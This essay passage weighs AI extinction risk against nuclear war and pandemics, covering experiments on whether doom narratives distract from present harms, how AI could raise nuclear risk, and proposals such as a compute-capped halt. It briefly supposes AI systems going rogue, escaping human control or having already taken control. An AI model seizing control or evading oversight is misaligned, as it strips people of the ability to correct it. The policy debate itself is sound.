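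How much support a proposal needs also depends on how much it would restrict people. Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to billions of deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor put a burden on the other side, since they think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a small chance of extinction is enough to justify research and monitoring, which restrict almost nobody. A ban on a technology that could also cure diseases needs much stronger support.

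*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. It points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

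AI already helps people spread false information and make fake pornography, and it can reproduce human prejudices in decisions about people's lives. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for less talk of an AI doomsday and more attention to such problems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) likewise argues that speculation about extinction hinders regulation of present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had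 rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed participants' ratings. The earlier result comes from the first experiment for the two questions about ability and from the second for the other two. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results to account for some appearing true by chance.

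| What participants rated | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly luck |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, possibly luck | +0.07, possibly luck |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred (1–10) | −0.42, a borderline result | +0.11, possibly luck |

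The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about discrimination. But participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A few headlines may also have less effect than years of news coverage.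 The published results compare only dangers from AI, so they don't show whether warnings about AI draw attention away from nuclear war and pandemics.

Other evidence is less direct. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Fears of catastrophe had clearly not crowded out other concerns, though a question about five years is weak evidence of how experts view the rest of the century. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public campaigns, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction may be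 too remote a subject to distract most people for long.

Company executives and officials could still use warnings about extinction to distract from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little evidence that they have done so, and suggests that ChatGPT's success increased both investment in AI and fear of it. But it accepts that warnings could distract if they were abstract, concerned only future systems and played down present harms. That is a reason to object to particular warnings, but it doesn't affect whether AI could kill everyone, and someone who works on discrimination by AI can consistently believe that it might.

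### How the threats affect one another

An accurate ranking of AI, nuclear war and pandemics could still be a poor guide to policy, because each threat can change the others. The Federation of American Scientists describes risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and says AI could increase all three at once. It could make attackers more capable, add weaknesses to the systems they attack and leave less time to respond. If each factor rose by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73% (1.2³).

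Nuclear war is the clearest example of a risk that AI could increase. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could lead to war as well as to loss of control over AI. A government that feared a sudden attack might automate more of its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. It might also fear that a rival could use AI to find its submarines or stop its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate. Some experts think countermeasures would prevent this, but in a crisis the fear could be just as dangerous if it were mistaken, because a country that expected to lose its weapons would have a reason to use them first.

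AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help countries check that others are keeping arms control agreements, and might reduce the misunderstandings that lead to war. In medicine, AI that helps an attacker design a pathogen might also help a laboratory find a treatment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that existing systems, too, could worsen other threats or help people deal with them, even without becoming superintelligent.

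Ranking threats by probability can mislead a government about which to address first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe this century is 6% from nuclear war and 3% from AI, and that 2 of the 6 percentage points exist only because of an AI race. An agreement that ended the race would remove those 2 points and might halve the risk from AI, for a total reduction of 3.5 points. Disarmament that halved the other 4 points of nuclear risk would remove only 2. The government would do better to start with AI, even though it ranks lower.

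The result would be different if AI were preventing wars. If better monitoring by AI had already lowered the nuclear risk from 8% to 6%, a halt that removed the monitoring would raise it back to 8%. So governments need to estimate how much each measure would change the total risk, which they can't work out from separate percentages for AI and nuclear weapons.

Measures against one AI danger can also make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it widely. If only a few closely watched organisations had powerful AI, it would be harder for terrorists to get and easier for governments to monitor. But whoever controlled those organisations would have enormous power, and a single failure could affect everyone.

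### Common defences or a halt

People who have thought carefully about the comparison recommend very different policies.

| Source | Position on stopping or restricting AI | Measures they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Vermeer, in Scientific American | Rejects a shutdown | Fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, AI safety research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands | Stronger computer security, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, AI for defenders |
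| Rendall and colleagues | Oppose a race to superintelligence | American safety measures and cooperation with China |
| Scher and colleagues | Want to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Limits on training and research, with monitoring of AI chips |

Most of Vermeer's list would be worth doing even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Fewer warheads would mean fewer deaths in a nuclear war whether a president or a machine started it. The list offers less protection against an AI that had already taken control and could choose other methods. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory therefore criticises RAND's advice and calls a "wait and see" approach irresponsible.

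Vermeer also rejects a shutdown too quickly when he says it would make sense only if people did not care much about the benefits of AI. Someone could care a great deal about new medicines and still accept a delay to avoid a 10% chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so their plan would mainly harm people who needed something that only more advanced AI could provide. Over several decades, that could be a very large number of people.

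Whether a halt could work depends partly on whether AI has a bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it doesn't, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They expect that a government trying to stop the spread of AI would need more and more control over what people can publish and build. They prefer making attacks harder to carry out, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material, which would also stop attackers who never used AI.

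Scher and colleagues think computer chips are the bottleneck, because developers of the most advanced AI need thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Their draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs above 10²² would need approval, and nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join.

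Both sides are partly right about chips as a bottleneck. Developers need large numbers of them now, but better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, which is the kind of growing control that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Better methods also make a halt harder to enforce the longer governments wait, so a halt would be most likely to succeed when governments had the least evidence that it was necessary.

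Enforcing a halt could itself be dangerous. The draft allows the coalition to disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions and other pressure fail, which might mean a police raid on a small company or a war with a country that has nuclear weapons. Lawfare describes a common approach to catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify, called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin favours a halt if AI could kill everyone and enforcing the halt could not. If a war over enforcement could also kill everyone, maximin favours neither policy, and governments would have to judge which outcome was more likely.
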